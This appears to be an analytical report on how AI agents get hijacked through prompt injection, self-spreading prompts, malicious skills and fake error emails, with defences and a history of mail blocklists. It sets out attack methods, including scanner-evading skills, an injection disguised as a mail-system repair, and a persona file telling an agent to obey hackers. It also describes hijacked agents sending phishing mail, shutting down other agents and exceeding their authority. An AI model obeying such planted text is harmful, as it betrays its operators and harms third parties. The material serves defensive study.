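ClawHub also said that its automated reviews and scans block malicious releases. *AgentWorm*, by Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), provides some evidence on how well a scanner can do this. They tested malicious skills on Hermes Agent, an alternative to OpenClaw that checks each new skill against more than 65 rules. The scanner blocked their original skills every time, but found nothing wrong with versions rewritten to evade it. The rewritten skills succeeded in 57 per cent of trials, compared with 91 per cent for the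 originals on OpenClaw with the same model. Rules of this kind detect suspicious commands, but the harmful part of a skill can be an ordinary sentence of advice to the agent.

### Prompts that spread from agent to agent

Planted instructions can also tell an agent to pass them on to other agents, so the attacker needs to hijack only the first one. Such a self-spreading prompt differs from the AI-driven worm that Mogensen (2026) reported on in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. That prototype is malicious software that uses AI, while a self-spreading prompt is only text that other people's agents carry out and spread.

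Morris II, an earlier prototype of a self-spreading prompt, spread between simple email assistants in a laboratory. In 2026 researchers began testing such prompts on agents that people actually run. Zhang and colleagues used unmodified OpenClaw agents that shared chat channels on an isolated network. Their prompt caused an agent to copy it into the agent's own standing instructions. After a restart, the agent carried out a harmful task and then passed the prompt to other agents in its ordinary messages. A trial counted as a success only if the prompt stayed in the instructions, the task ran and the agent passed the prompt on.

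The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models, three harmful tasks and three routes of infection. The attack succeeded in 63 per cent of them. A malicious skill worked in 82 per cent of trials, a direct message in 55 per cent and a web page in 51 per cent. Allowing each infected agent up to three attempts raised the success rate, from 54 to 78 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2.

An outbreak grows only if each compromised agent turns more than one other before somebody cleans it. If an agent meets *k* others in each round of contact and turns each with probability *s*, it produces *k* × *s* new cases per round. Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts per round, so the model that gave in most often produced 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new cases. They also calculated where an outbreak would settle if operators cleaned a fraction *c* of the infected agents in every round:

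final infected share = 1 + ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 + *k* × *s*).

| Model | Success | New cases per round | Final share, 5% cleaned per round | Final share, 50% cleaned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 4.2 | 97% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 3.9 | 97% | 56% |
| GLM-5 | 56% | 2.8 | 96% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 2.8 | 96% | 48% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 2.0 | 95% | 37% |

An outbreak grows much more easily when cleaning is slow. If operators clean 5 per cent of infected agents per round, an agent stays infected for 20 rounds on average, so the outbreak can keep going if each infected agent infects one other every ten rounds.

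The researchers measured the success rates, but they assumed that agents make five contacts per round and that every agent can reach every other. With one contact per round and half the infected agents cleaned, the outbreak in their model dies out. They expect slower spread in real channels, where people also post and may notice a strange request to change an agent's settings.

The number of contacts matters even more for email, because most recipients do not have an agent that reads and answers their mail. If one recipient in ten has such an agent and 40 per cent of those agents obey the prompt, it has to reach more than 25 new people from each infected mailbox to keep spreading. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler predicts that attackers will wait until most people have connected AI to their mail. This is one commentator's forecast, but the arithmetic supports his reasoning.

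The route also affects how far a prompt travels. Zhang and colleagues followed 90 chains of infection for up to five steps. On average, chains lasted 4.8 steps when they used a skill, 4.1 when they used a web page, and 3.0 when they used direct messages. Agents reword the messages they pass on, which gradually weakens the instructions, whereas a skill or a web page reaches every victim unchanged. But every infection through a skill or a web page depends on one hosted file that somebody can take down.

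In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) wrote prompts designed to survive this rewording. Their attack spread across three open-source agent systems in three steps, with no human action after the first message. They withheld the systems' names and the detailed success rates until the developers could respond, so the paper shows that a prompt can spread between different products but not how often this would happen.

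In June 2026, GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models, found self-spreading prompts in those models. OpenAI published the finding in September. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to answer an email about a training session. Hidden text in the email led the agent to quote the whole message in its reply, including the hidden text. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) notes that all of this happened in simulation and that each example involved one agent copying the text, not a chain of infections. Because a reply goes back to the sender, such a prompt would also have to get into mail to new people to spread further.

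### Stopping the spread

Warnings in an agent's standing instructions helped only somewhat in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Across four models, general advice to be careful reduced the attack success rate from 65 to 55 per cent. The strictest warning they could find, which barred the agent from ever changing its own files at a stranger's request, reduced it to 37 per cent. The agent reads the warning and the attacker's text together and has no reliable way to decide which takes priority.

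Restricting the commands an agent may run stopped the harmful task every time, but 70 per cent of agents still passed the prompt on to other agents. Their operators would have suffered little and might not have noticed anything.

Only a sandbox, which isolates everything the agent's tools do, stopped the spread completely. It discards changes to the agent's files at the end of each session, so the prompt cannot persist there. OpenClaw includes a sandbox, but operators have to turn it on. The researchers checked 82 readable configuration files on GitHub and found none that enabled it. More than half of the files required a password or token for the control panel. This keeps out strangers who connect directly, but it doesn't block text that arrives through a channel the agent is allowed to read. People who publish their configuration may not be typical, and many of the files were templates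 or backups.

Zha and Wang proposed a more selective defence. They describe a persistent infection as a sequence in time:

*W*(*f*, *t*<sub>w</sub>) ≺ *R*(*f*, *t*<sub>r</sub>) ≺ *A*(*t*<sub>a</sub>).

The agent writes outside text to a file, the model later reads that file, and the agent then takes a risky action. Each step is harmless without the others. One system labels outside text, keeps the label when the agent stores the text, and blocks the model from reading it later. If the agent must read outside text, the system limits what the agent may do afterwards, much like the rule that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text.

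A proof shows that an infection cannot complete this sequence if the system enforces all its rules. The proof assumes that the labels stay with the text even when a model summarises it, and it covers only text that an agent stores. A prompt that goes straight from an incoming email into a reply is never stored, so only the limits on what the agent may send could stop it.

### Planted instructions on the open web

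Two studies from April 2026 searched for hidden instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that leaves out most social media. Google searched for phrases typical of such instructions, had its Gemini model sort the results and then checked them by hand. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners.

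The malicious group grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute number, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that the security company Forcepoint published examples from real web pages in the same week as Google.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025. They confirmed 12,075 hidden or open instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses. Further finds from Censys and Shodan brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

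Site owners had placed 78 per cent of these themselves. The researchers sorted the instructions by purpose, and one instruction could have several:

| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
| Influence what the AI system recommends | 1,521 |
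| Extract secrets or the system's instructions | 13 |

Most of the disruptive instructions asked for nonsense such as random numbers, and only 157 contained destructive commands. None of the categories involves recruiting agents to use against other people. Much of what the study found reflects a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their content.

The researchers also tested whether models followed the instructions. They gave 13 models pages containing 100 of them, in four formats, and asked for a summary. Small models followed the instructions in 8 per cent of cases when given plain text. Closed commercial models did so in 0.6 per cent of cases across all formats. Plain text was the riskiest format because it removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. In six cases a model pointed out the attack but still followed the instruction.

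These rates are far below the 63 per cent in the *AgentWorm* trials, but the tests differ. Khodayari and colleagues used instructions that site owners had already written and asked for a summary. Zhang and colleagues tailored their text to one agent system, allowed back-and-forth argument with the victim agent and gave that agent tools. The low rates mostly reflect how little effort people currently put into planted instructions.

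Both web studies could also miss a well-made attack, because they searched for known phrases such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. In the trials by Spira and colleagues, the files that got assistants to run a program contained no such phrase and looked like normal project documentation. Neither web study focused on repositories, skills or email, where the laboratory attacks took place. The evidence so far shows that planted instructions are common enough to find, mostly crude and slowly increasing, but it gives little indication of whether anyone is preparing a botnet.

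### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

David C's argument that prompt injection may never be fully preventable has support from OpenAI, which sells agents. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes defences for its Atlas browser, OpenAI compared the problem to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

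Models have become much harder to hijack since then. OpenAI's attack model, GPT-Red, found successful attacks in 84 per cent of test scenarios, against 13 per cent for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. OpenAI used these attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed one-sixth as often on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection as its best model of four months earlier. IT Brief UK reported that Sol resisted 99.95 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI has since added self-spreading prompts to its training for future models.

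A failure rate of 0.05 per cent is one in 2,000. It was measured on a kind of attack included in the model's training, so a new kind might succeed more often, and the rate may not carry over to text planted in files or web pages. If it did, a self-spreading prompt would die out, because each infected agent would need more than 2,000 contacts to infect one other. A planted package would still hijack about five of every 10,000 agents that fetched it, and its author could easily plant more.

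Operators also choose different models, and some choose older or smaller ones because they are cheaper or can run on their own machines. In the *AgentWorm* trials, the same attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time with one model and 84 per cent with another. An attacker who leaves instructions where any agent can fetch them does not need to know which operators chose weaker models, because those operators' agents are more likely to follow the instructions.

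## What a hijacked agent can do to outsiders

A hijacked agent can harm outsiders only through the tools its operator has given it. It can use a browser to send requests to a website, a mailbox to write to people who trust its operator, or a command line to install a program that attacks others without further input from the model.

### Crawlers that deliver other people's attacks

Attackers used other people's software to reach their victims long before language models existed. A search engine's crawler fetches web pages, collects the links on them and later fetches those too. In *Against the System*, Zalewski (2001) argued that anyone could use crawlers to carry out attacks by posting the right links. Many web servers at the time ran scripts that handled unusual input badly, so a request for a specially written address could make a server run an attacker's command. An attacker who sends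 the request directly leaves a network address in the victim's log, but if the attacker posts it as a link and a crawler follows it, the log shows only the crawler's address.

Zalewski wrote that an attacker can exploit web crawlers without having to compromise them. He tested this with a short page of links to his own server, using the word "attack" in place of a real command. After a few weeks the crawlers of AltaVista, Lycos and dozens of others found the page, and days later they came back and requested the links. Some skipped links to scripts or unusual ports, but most of the powerful crawlers requested those too.

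He also imagined a worm that relies on crawlers to carry out its attacks. On each machine it infects, it publishes attack links to 10,000 random addresses and waits for crawlers to follow them. If one link in a thousand works, each infected machine leads to ten more, and those ten lead to a hundred more.

Zalewski thought the author of the page was the obvious person to blame, but very hard to find, because many crawlers kept no record of where they had picked up a link. He expected the law would eventually make crawler developers filter links or compensate victims, much as it had made the music-sharing service Napster filter its users' files. He doubted filtering could work, since there were too many known flaws to recognise. A website could ask crawlers to stay away, but it would then disappear from search results.

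Attackers later used the method on real sites. *Google Bot activity abused doing SQL Injection Attacks* (Paganini, 2013) reported that Google's crawler had delivered SQL injection, an older attack on databases, to a client of the security firm Sucuri, which began blocking Google's addresses that year. *Hiding Behind the Shoulders of Giants* (Zarras and Maggi, 2017) is an academic study of the technique. In 2018, F5's *Abusing Googlebot Services to Deliver Crypto Mining Malware* described how attackers used the same crawler to spread cryptocurrency-mining malware. The first malicious request seemed to come from an ordinary script, not from Google. F5 thought the attacker was probably still developing the attack.

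An attacker can use an agent with a browser in place of a crawler, and can direct it in plain language. For *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) built a travel website and posted comments on it that contained instructions to agents. One comment was disguised as a system note that the page was out of date, with a link to a supposedly newer version. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent that had been reading the page for its user, followed the link to the BBC's website, in what would have looked to the BBC like a normal visit.

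### One request to ChatGPT, thousands to the victim

In January 2025, Benjamin Flesch, a German security researcher, disclosed a flaw that let a stranger multiply ChatGPT's visits to web pages. When ChatGPT cites web pages, it can pass their links to a separate service that fetches details from each page. AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025) reproduces Flesch's advisory, which describes the attack as follows:

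1. The attacker sends the service one request with a long list of links. All of them lead to the victim's site, but each is written a little differently.
2. The service does not check for duplicates or limit the length of the list. It requests every link at once, from OpenAI's servers in Microsoft's cloud.
3. The victim's log fills with requests from OpenAI's addresses within the same second, all labelled "ChatGPT-User". Nothing in the log identifies the attacker.

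Claburn reported in The Register that the flaw could turn one request to the service into 20 to 5,000 or more requests to the victim, which might or might not be enough to bring a particular site down. The victim would see about 20 different source addresses, according to Qrator's *How ChatGPT accidentally became a DDoS weapon* (2025). The attacker reportedly needed no account.

The amplification factor depends on what one counts. In requests, it is 20 to 5,000. In bytes, the usual measure for reflectors, it is much smaller, because the attacker has to send every link. A link in Flesch's demonstration takes up about 50 bytes, so a list of 5,000 comes to 250 kilobytes. The request line and browser label in the victim's log come to about 120 bytes per visit, or 600 kilobytes in total:

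600 / 250 = 2.4.

The traffic needed to open each connection would raise this figure somewhat, and compression would lower it. But answering requests usually strains a website more than receiving them. If every link led to a 100-kilobyte image, the victim would have to send 500 megabytes.

| Measure | Attacker sends | Effect on the victim | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 | Receives 5,000 | 5,000 |
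| Bytes received | 250 kilobytes | Receives 600 kilobytes | 2.4 |
| Bytes sent in reply, at 100 kilobytes each | 250 kilobytes | Sends 500 megabytes | 2,000 |

The flaw was therefore a poor way to fill a victim's incoming connection and a good way to exhaust a web server.

OpenAI had not fixed the flaw by 10 January, when Flesch published his advisory after his reports went unanswered. CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* reported a later update from Flesch, which said that OpenAI disabled the service after news outlets covered the story and that the demonstration stopped working. Qrator dates the shutdown to late January 2025. It says that if OpenAI brought the service back, a lasting repair would need a check for duplicates, a maximum number of links and a limit on how fast the crawler visits any one site.

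In the terms used for older attacks, this service was a reflector. The attacker named the victim in the request itself and didn't need a false return address, so blocking forged packets would not have helped. But one company owned the whole service and could end the problem with a single change. Flesch found that the service would answer a question if he put one in the list instead of a link, so a language model was involved, but the flood did not depend on the model following anyone's instructions.

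### Why browser agents are slow at flooding

A hijacked browser agent is far less suited to flooding than that service was. Shapira and colleagues placed an image on their travel site telling agents to keep refreshing the page until more content appeared. OpenOperator, an open-source browser agent, refreshed the page for several minutes and then crashed.

A browser agent consults its model before each step, which takes time and money. Suppose it reloads a page once every five seconds. To produce 5,000 requests a second, an attacker would need

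5,000 × 5 = 25,000 agents.

If each step cost one cent, the flood would cost $50 a second, or $180,000 an hour. The operators would pay this, not the attacker, but some of them would probably notice, as would a provider that hosted many of the agents. An attacker would get more out of a few well-chosen requests, such as Zalewski's attack links or a false complaint submitted through a form.

### Messages from the operator's own accounts

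Phishing messages trick people into sending money or valuable information such as passwords. They work better when they come from someone the recipient knows, and a hijacked agent with access to a user's mailbox can send them to the user's contacts from the user's address.

In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Their Reddit post claimed that the user was testing how the agent handled urgent email, and linked to an attacker's page with further instructions and a prewritten message. In one version, the message told the user's mother that her child's wallet and phone had been stolen and asked her to send rent money to a friend's payment account.

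The agent sent the message in all ten trials. The attacker did not need the mother's name or address, because the instructions were to look for a contact called "Mom". The mother would have received a message from her child's real account, written in the first person and delivered by the usual mail server.

Ten trials are few, and the set-up favoured the attacker. The researchers put the mailbox password in the agent's standing instructions because this agent could not use a browser that was already logged in. They would have preferred to test MultiOn, which worked inside the user's own browser, but its maker had taken it offline. The success rate also applies only to agents that had already reached the Reddit post.

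Reddit's reputation also helped mislead the agent. In a related test, the researchers tried to get the agent to enter the user's card details on a fraudulent site. It did so in all ten trials when it reached the site through Reddit, but in none of ten when they gave it the site's address directly.

Models have improved since then, and crude instructions now usually fail. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested ten kinds of attack on six recent models. Nine were existing methods or variations on them, and these got the agent to send a phishing message in 4 to 34 per cent of trials. The tenth, which the researchers designed, succeeded in 81 of 120 trials (67.5 per cent). Its successes ranged from 10 of 20 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 16 of 20 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with GLM-4.6.

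In their method, the attacker's email contains a fake error report from the mail system and a rule for dealing with the error. For example, it might report a fault in the outbox and state that pending drafts have to be sent again. The agent is not told to abandon its task, but it concludes that it must repair the fault before finishing, and the "repair" is sending the attacker's message. When the researchers removed the fake error report, success across all their attack goals fell from 73.5 to 23.1 per cent, so the wording of the rule alone did not account for the higher rate.

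Wu and colleagues then tried the method on 63 real email applications and eventually hijacked every one, usually within two attempts. The agent had to send private mail to an account the researchers controlled, so these trials measured theft from the operator, not phishing. An application that can email a private document to a stranger is also technically able to send fraudulent messages to the operator's contacts, but its model might be more likely to refuse one task than the other. In the controlled trials, theft succeeded somewhat more often than phishing.

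Of the 63 applications, 57 carried out such actions without asking the user. The other six required confirmation for sensitive operations, which gives the user a chance to stop a strange message before anyone receives it.

Three defences in the study greatly reduced the attack's overall success rate, which was 73.5 per cent without them. Checking the agent's behaviour for signs of hijacking before an action went ahead cut it to 37.5 per cent, and limiting the agent to the tools its task called for cut it to 26.7 per cent. The third defence, built by the researchers, checked with the mail provider whether the reported error existed, then checked whether the proposed action fitted the user's task. It blocked all 480 attacks. But the same team wrote the attack and the defence, and did not adapt the attack in response. An attacker could look for a different lie that the mail provider cannot check.

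An attacker may also be able to change a hijacked agent's orders without hijacking it again. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment in which an outsider got an agent to save a link in its memory to a shared document, called its constitution, that the outsider could still edit. The agent later followed new instructions added to the document. It tried to shut down other agents, removed people from a chat server and sent unauthorised emails. It also shared the document with other agents without being told to. The document worked as a simple form of command and control. This was one case study, so it gives no success rate.

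Social media accounts are open to the same abuse. A comment on Shapira and colleagues' travel site led Do Browser, an agent that runs inside the user's browser, to publish a confession of theft on the user's Twitter account. Operator usually asked before posting, but not when the user had told it to handle the task "end-to-end". In these tests the posts embarrassed the user, but an attacker could also have the agent post a fraudulent investment offer to the user's followers.

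### Installing ordinary bot software

An attacker who can get an agent to run a program is no longer limited by the model's speed and cost. Li and colleagues asked Computer Use to download a VPN, a program that sends a computer's traffic through another network. A Reddit post directed the agent to a website that the researchers had designed to look suspicious. In all ten trials in which the agent reached the post, it downloaded the file and ran it. Spira and colleagues similarly used a fake copy of a popular project to get coding assistants to run an attacker's program.

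The attacker supplies the page and the program, and the agent needs to make only one mistake, installing the program. The program can then take orders like any other bot, and its traffic reaches the victim from the operator's network address. Each further request uses almost no resources and involves no model that could refuse it. A provider that watches the agent's text might see the installation but not the attacks that follow.

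Attackers can also infect such machines without persuading an agent to do anything. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (July 2026) describes a botnet that scans the address ranges of cloud companies and has more than 20 ways to break in, some of them through MCP tool servers. It also collects passwords and information about AI services. The botnet treats a computer that runs AI software like any other badly protected server, though such a computer may hold valuable keys.

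### Why trusted sources are hard to block

The victim of any of these attacks has the same problem as someone who receives spam through an innocent company's mail server. Blocking the source stops the attack but also stops traffic the victim wants.

Website owners depend on search engines, so few would block Google. Some even exempt well-known crawlers from their security checks. ThreatX, a security company that recorded attacks coming from Yahoo's crawler, warned that such exemptions increase the risk. It could not work out how the attacker had gained control of the crawler. In Information Security Buzz's *Google Web Crawler Hacked To Perform SQL Injections* (2013), Amichai Shulman, the technology chief of the security company Imperva, said the attacker also benefits because the first traces lead investigators to the search engine.

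Site owners face a similar choice with AI companies' crawlers. OpenAI lets them use robots.txt, a file that crawlers read before visiting a site, to allow its search crawler but refuse the one that collects training material. An owner can refuse all visits of one kind this way, but can't accept a crawler's ordinary visits while refusing those an attacker has arranged, because the same crawler makes both.

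The mother in the Reddit example could block her child's email address, but she would then lose her child's genuine messages too. A filter that judges senders by their past behaviour would probably trust the address because of its years of ordinary correspondence. A filter that checks the text of the message may still recognise a request for money. The attacker's original email to the agent is harder to catch. Four widely used spam and phishing detectors flagged between 5 and 9 per cent of the emails that Wu and colleagues used to hijack agents, probably because those emails look like technical notices and don't ask a human reader for anything.

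### What slows an attacker down

Cost is the main limit on attacks that need the model at every step. It rules out large floods but hardly matters for phishing. A phishing message that takes 20 steps at a cent each costs the operator 20 cents, and the attacker may gain a month's rent. Mail providers limit how many messages an account can send in a day, so an attacker needs many agents to send a large volume, though one message from each may be enough to exploit personal trust.

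Agents also differ from the crawlers of 2001 in the records they can leave. The program around an agent can keep the text the agent read and every tool request it made, so an operator who looks has a good chance of finding the planted instruction. Shapira and colleagues recommended logging sensitive actions, limiting the number of actions per task and asking the user for confirmation, but they also described weaknesses in each measure. Logging does not stop an attack in progress, and a limit on actions does not prevent a single harmful one. Confirmation removes much of an agent's convenience, and an attacker may avoid it by making a risky step look like part of the task.

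The model may also refuse the attacker's instructions, but it is less likely to do so when the attacker disguises their purpose. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the models refused most plain requests to send phishing mail but carried out most of those disguised as repairs.

### Attacks that have already happened

Reports of "AI agents attacking" organisations became common in 2026, but they describe different situations. For third parties, the important distinction is whether the agent belonged to the attacker or to someone who had set it up for legitimate work.

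| Situation | Documented examples | Did an outsider hijack a working agent? | Did it attack third parties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker runs the agent | BOSSAI and two campaigns reported in July 2026 | No | Yes |
| Attacker installs an agent on a hacked machine | Carbonato | No | Yes, by spreading to other machines |
| Hijacked agent harms its operator | Malicious skills on ClawHub | Attempts, with an unknown number of successes | Not shown |
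| Hijacked agent harms third parties | None confirmed | – | – |

The most detailed account of an attacker's own agents is *BOSSAI*, which the security company Acronis published in November 2026. Acronis traced the campaign to one person in Taiwan who ran 12 agents. Some built and maintained the infrastructure, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. The agents targeted hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, and the attacker broke into universities and emergency services and took medical data.

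Commercial models helped the attacker build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to find or exploit weaknesses, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open models also refused. The attacker then switched to locally run models that had been altered to remove their refusals, but these were less capable and made many mistakes. The agents had instructions not to bother their owner, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it to be outside their task.

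This case shows what agents can do to outsiders, but not that attackers need to hijack them, since anyone who wants an agent to scan and break into servers can run their own. Hijacking one would have let the attacker in Taiwan use somebody else's accounts and reputation while that person paid the bill. It would not have removed the refusals, because most hijacked agents use the same commercial models, though a disguised instruction might have avoided them.

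Attackers also used their own agents in the two July campaigns, which The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026) summarises. In one, a hacker in China connected the DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent and had it choose targets, find attack tools and launch attacks without human help. In the other, attackers let the same agent program run unattended against Thailand's Ministry of Finance and broke into several systems. The attackers Symantec observed also used their own agent and borrowed only the model behind it.

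Carbonato, the botnet in that article's title, is more like the older botnets. It looks for machines where Docker accepts commands from the internet without a password. Once in, it sets itself up to survive a clean-up, opens a connection to a relay in Costa Rica and searches nearby networks every five minutes for more victims. It also installs Hermes Agent, changing only the file that describes the agent's character. The new 39-line text tells the agent that it is an expert hacker called GH0ST and should do whatever its masters ask over Telegram, a messaging service. A model turns each message into commands, and the agent runs them on the hacked machine.

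The attacker broke into these machines by a conventional route and used an agent as a convenient way to control them remotely. The attacker did not hijack an agent, because the owners had not set one up. Ordinary scripts appear to do the spreading, and Carbonato could probably work without the model. Its agent's first priority is to collect passwords and keys to AI services, which suggests that its controllers, like other thieves, value access to models.

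Most of the evidence that criminals hijack agents to harm the agents' own operators is of attempts, such as the malicious skills on ClawHub and the few harmful instructions Google found on web pages.

None of the incidents described so far is a confirmed case of a hijacked agent attacking third parties. The nearest candidate is a pattern that Ullrich (2024), in *OpenAI Scans for Honeypots*, found in the logs of decoy servers. Visitors were requesting files from WordPress, a program for running websites, at addresses containing the text "%%target%%". It looked as though an attacker had forgotten to fill in a template. Nearly all of these requests since July 2024 had come from OpenAI's crawler.

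Ullrich suggested that OpenAI might have been visiting random addresses in search of content, or that somebody might have been triggering the scans through ChatGPT's "actions", a feature that lets it call outside services. Zalewski's old method is a third possibility, since a web page full of broken attack links would have drawn the crawler to the same addresses. Ullrich did not establish which explanation was right. Only the use of actions would involve anything like an agent, and even then the ChatGPT user might have been the attacker rather than the victim of a hijacking.

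Each of the other candidates lacks an essential element. Attackers used Google's crawler against third parties in 2013 and 2018, but it only followed links and had no language model to mislead. Flesch demonstrated the ChatGPT flaw but did not report that anybody had used it on a victim. The phishing messages in the studies by Li and by Wu went to accounts that the researchers controlled or had set up for the purpose.

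The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no hijacked agent has ever harmed a third party. To confirm a case, an investigator would have to trace the victim's harm to an action in the agent's log, and that action to text that a stranger had planted. The victim has evidence only of the harm, and the operator, who has the log and the planted text, may never hear of the complaint. A person who receives a fraudulent message from a friend's account will probably assume that someone stole the friend's password. If an agent has installed a bot, the bot's traffic looks the same as traffic from any other infected computer.

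Such attacks might also still be rare because criminals already know how to do much of the same work with infected computers and stolen mail accounts. In addition, few people in 2026 let an agent send mail without checking the message first. Hijacking an agent helps an attacker most when the agent has something a rented machine lacks, such as a trusted mailbox, and the number of agents with that kind of access is growing.

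## Blocklists: how open mail relays were closed and what an agent blocklist could list

Mail administrators first dealt with open relays by refusing mail from them. Blocklists let administrators share this work, because one group could keep a list of bad sources for thousands of mail servers to consult.

### How a mail server checks a blocklist

In 1997 two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started a list of network addresses that had sent them spam. They first distributed it to routers, which dropped all traffic from those addresses. But many network managers wanted to block only mail, as Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, recounts. Rand and Vixie therefore published the list through the domain name system, the directory that mail servers already used. Levine explains the method with an imaginary list called bad.example.com and the address 192.0.2.99:

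1. The list's operator decides that 192.0.2.99 is a source of spam and creates a directory entry named 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. This is the address with its four numbers in reverse order, followed by the name of the list.
2. When 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message, the receiving server looks up that name.
3. If the entry exists, the directory returns 127.0.0.2, which is a code for "listed". A second record can give the reason.
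4. The receiving server refuses the message and often passes the reason back to the sender. Some servers instead count the listing as one factor in a spam score.
5. The sender's administrator fixes the problem and asks the list's operator to delete the entry. Receiving servers store each answer only for a limited time, so they soon notice the change.

*Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) advises list operators to let entries expire and to answer removal requests within two days, or seven at most. Lewis and Sergeant also opposed charging for removal, which they thought came close to extortion. Some lists remove any address on request, because their detectors will soon catch it again if it is still sending spam.

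### Why relay owners responded

Before blocklists, an open relay mostly harmed people other than its owner, except when a spam run overloaded the server. Once a relay was listed, recipients refused its owner's legitimate mail too. According to Spamhaus, many lists added relays automatically soon after a spam run began. When their users' mail bounced, administrators learned of the problem, closed the relay and asked for removal. The pressure depended on blocking innocent users, since an owner whose own mail still arrived would have had little reason to act.

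Closing a relay also became easier. Some mail software had needed an unofficial patch, which administrators were reluctant to install. After Sendmail and other programs began to ship with relaying off, an ordinary upgrade was often enough, and new servers were closed by default.

### The Internet Mail Consortium's surveys

The Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association, measured the change five times. Each time, it took a random sample of 500 mail servers from the addresses on its own mailing lists. A program connected to each server as a stranger and tried to send a message to an outside address. The results are in Hoffman (2002), in *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*:

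| Date | Accepted the message | Delivered the message |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 57.6% | 51.8% |
| July 1998 | 40.6% | 36.4% |
| July 1999 | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| January 2001 | 11.0% | 6.4% |
| August 2002 | 3.2% | 0.4% |

Of the best-known figures from these surveys, the "over 55%" in Hoffman (1998), *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*, counts servers that accepted the message, while the later figures of over 6 per cent and under 1 per cent count servers that delivered it. Delivery is the better measure because some servers accept a message and then discard it. By that measure, the share of open relays fell from just over half to 2 servers in 500. The 2002 estimate rests on only those two servers, so the true share could have been as high as 1.4 per cent.

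In the RIPE mailing list's *IMC Update for February, 1998* (1998), Piet Beertema objected that the survey's 500 servers were a tiny part of the total. That objection is weak, since a random sample of 500 gives a result within about four percentage points. His more serious objection was that the survey tested only each domain's main mail server. He believed there were many more open workstations, even on networks whose main server was closed.

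Spamhaus's figures suggest that he had a point. Spamhaus estimated that 200,000 to 250,000 open relays were active in 2002, the year the survey found almost none. Both findings can be right if most of the remaining relays did not receive mail for anybody's address.

The amount of spam that a typical user received rose significantly between the last two surveys, so closing most of the tested servers was not enough to reduce spam. Hoffman went further and concluded that the amount of spam was unrelated to the number of open relays. The surveys do not support that claim, because spam might have risen even faster if the relays had stayed open. Spammers probably still had enough capacity, since 200,000 remaining relays could carry two billion messages a day if each forwarded 10,000.

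### Whether lists or defaults did more

From January 1998 to January 2001, the share of servers that delivered the test message fell by about 30 per cent every six months. The decline did not speed up noticeably when relay blocklists spread in 1999. Gradual replacement of old software would produce such a steady fall, but one reason administrators replaced software was that their servers had been listed. The surveys recorded neither the software nor whether a server was on a list, so they cannot separate the two causes.

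Sendmail's new default probably does not explain much of the first fall, since the new version came out only two months before the July 1998 survey. A default also affects only people who install or upgrade the software, and the owner of a working server can put off upgrading for years. Most likely, blocklists gave existing owners a reason to close their relays, while the new defaults made that easier and kept new servers from becoming open relays.

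Anderson (2005) disagreed in a debate about mail standards. He wrote that abuse of open relays had almost disappeared since the relay blocklists shut down in 2003, and that open relays had never had anything to do with spam. Tony Finch replied that the mail servers he knew of received 2,000 to 4,000 relay attempts a day. The timing Anderson described is also poor evidence against the lists. Spammers were moving to other insecure servers and infected computers during 2003, which would explain both why abuse fell and why the lists, no longer needed, closed.

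Spammers never completely stopped looking for relays. Word to the Wise's *Open relays* (2013) reports that its decoy servers recorded more than 100,000 relay attempts in March 2010.

### The end of the Open Relay Database

The Open Relay Database (ORDB), a blocklist run by Danish volunteers, closed in December 2006 after about five years. The number of relays it listed fell in late 2004 and then stayed at about 225,000, according to the Associated Press' *Open Relay Database Ceases As Spammers Evolve* (2006). Some owners had evidently ignored the pressure to close their relays, though some listings may have been out of date. The volunteers admitted in a farewell note, quoted in Higgins' *Spam Service Shuttered*, that they had done very little work on the list for some time.

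By then, spammers were sending most of their mail through infected home computers. Levine told the Associated Press that there were far more of these than there had ever been open relays. The volunteers decided not to list them, because it would have meant much more work and added little to what Spamhaus and others already offered.

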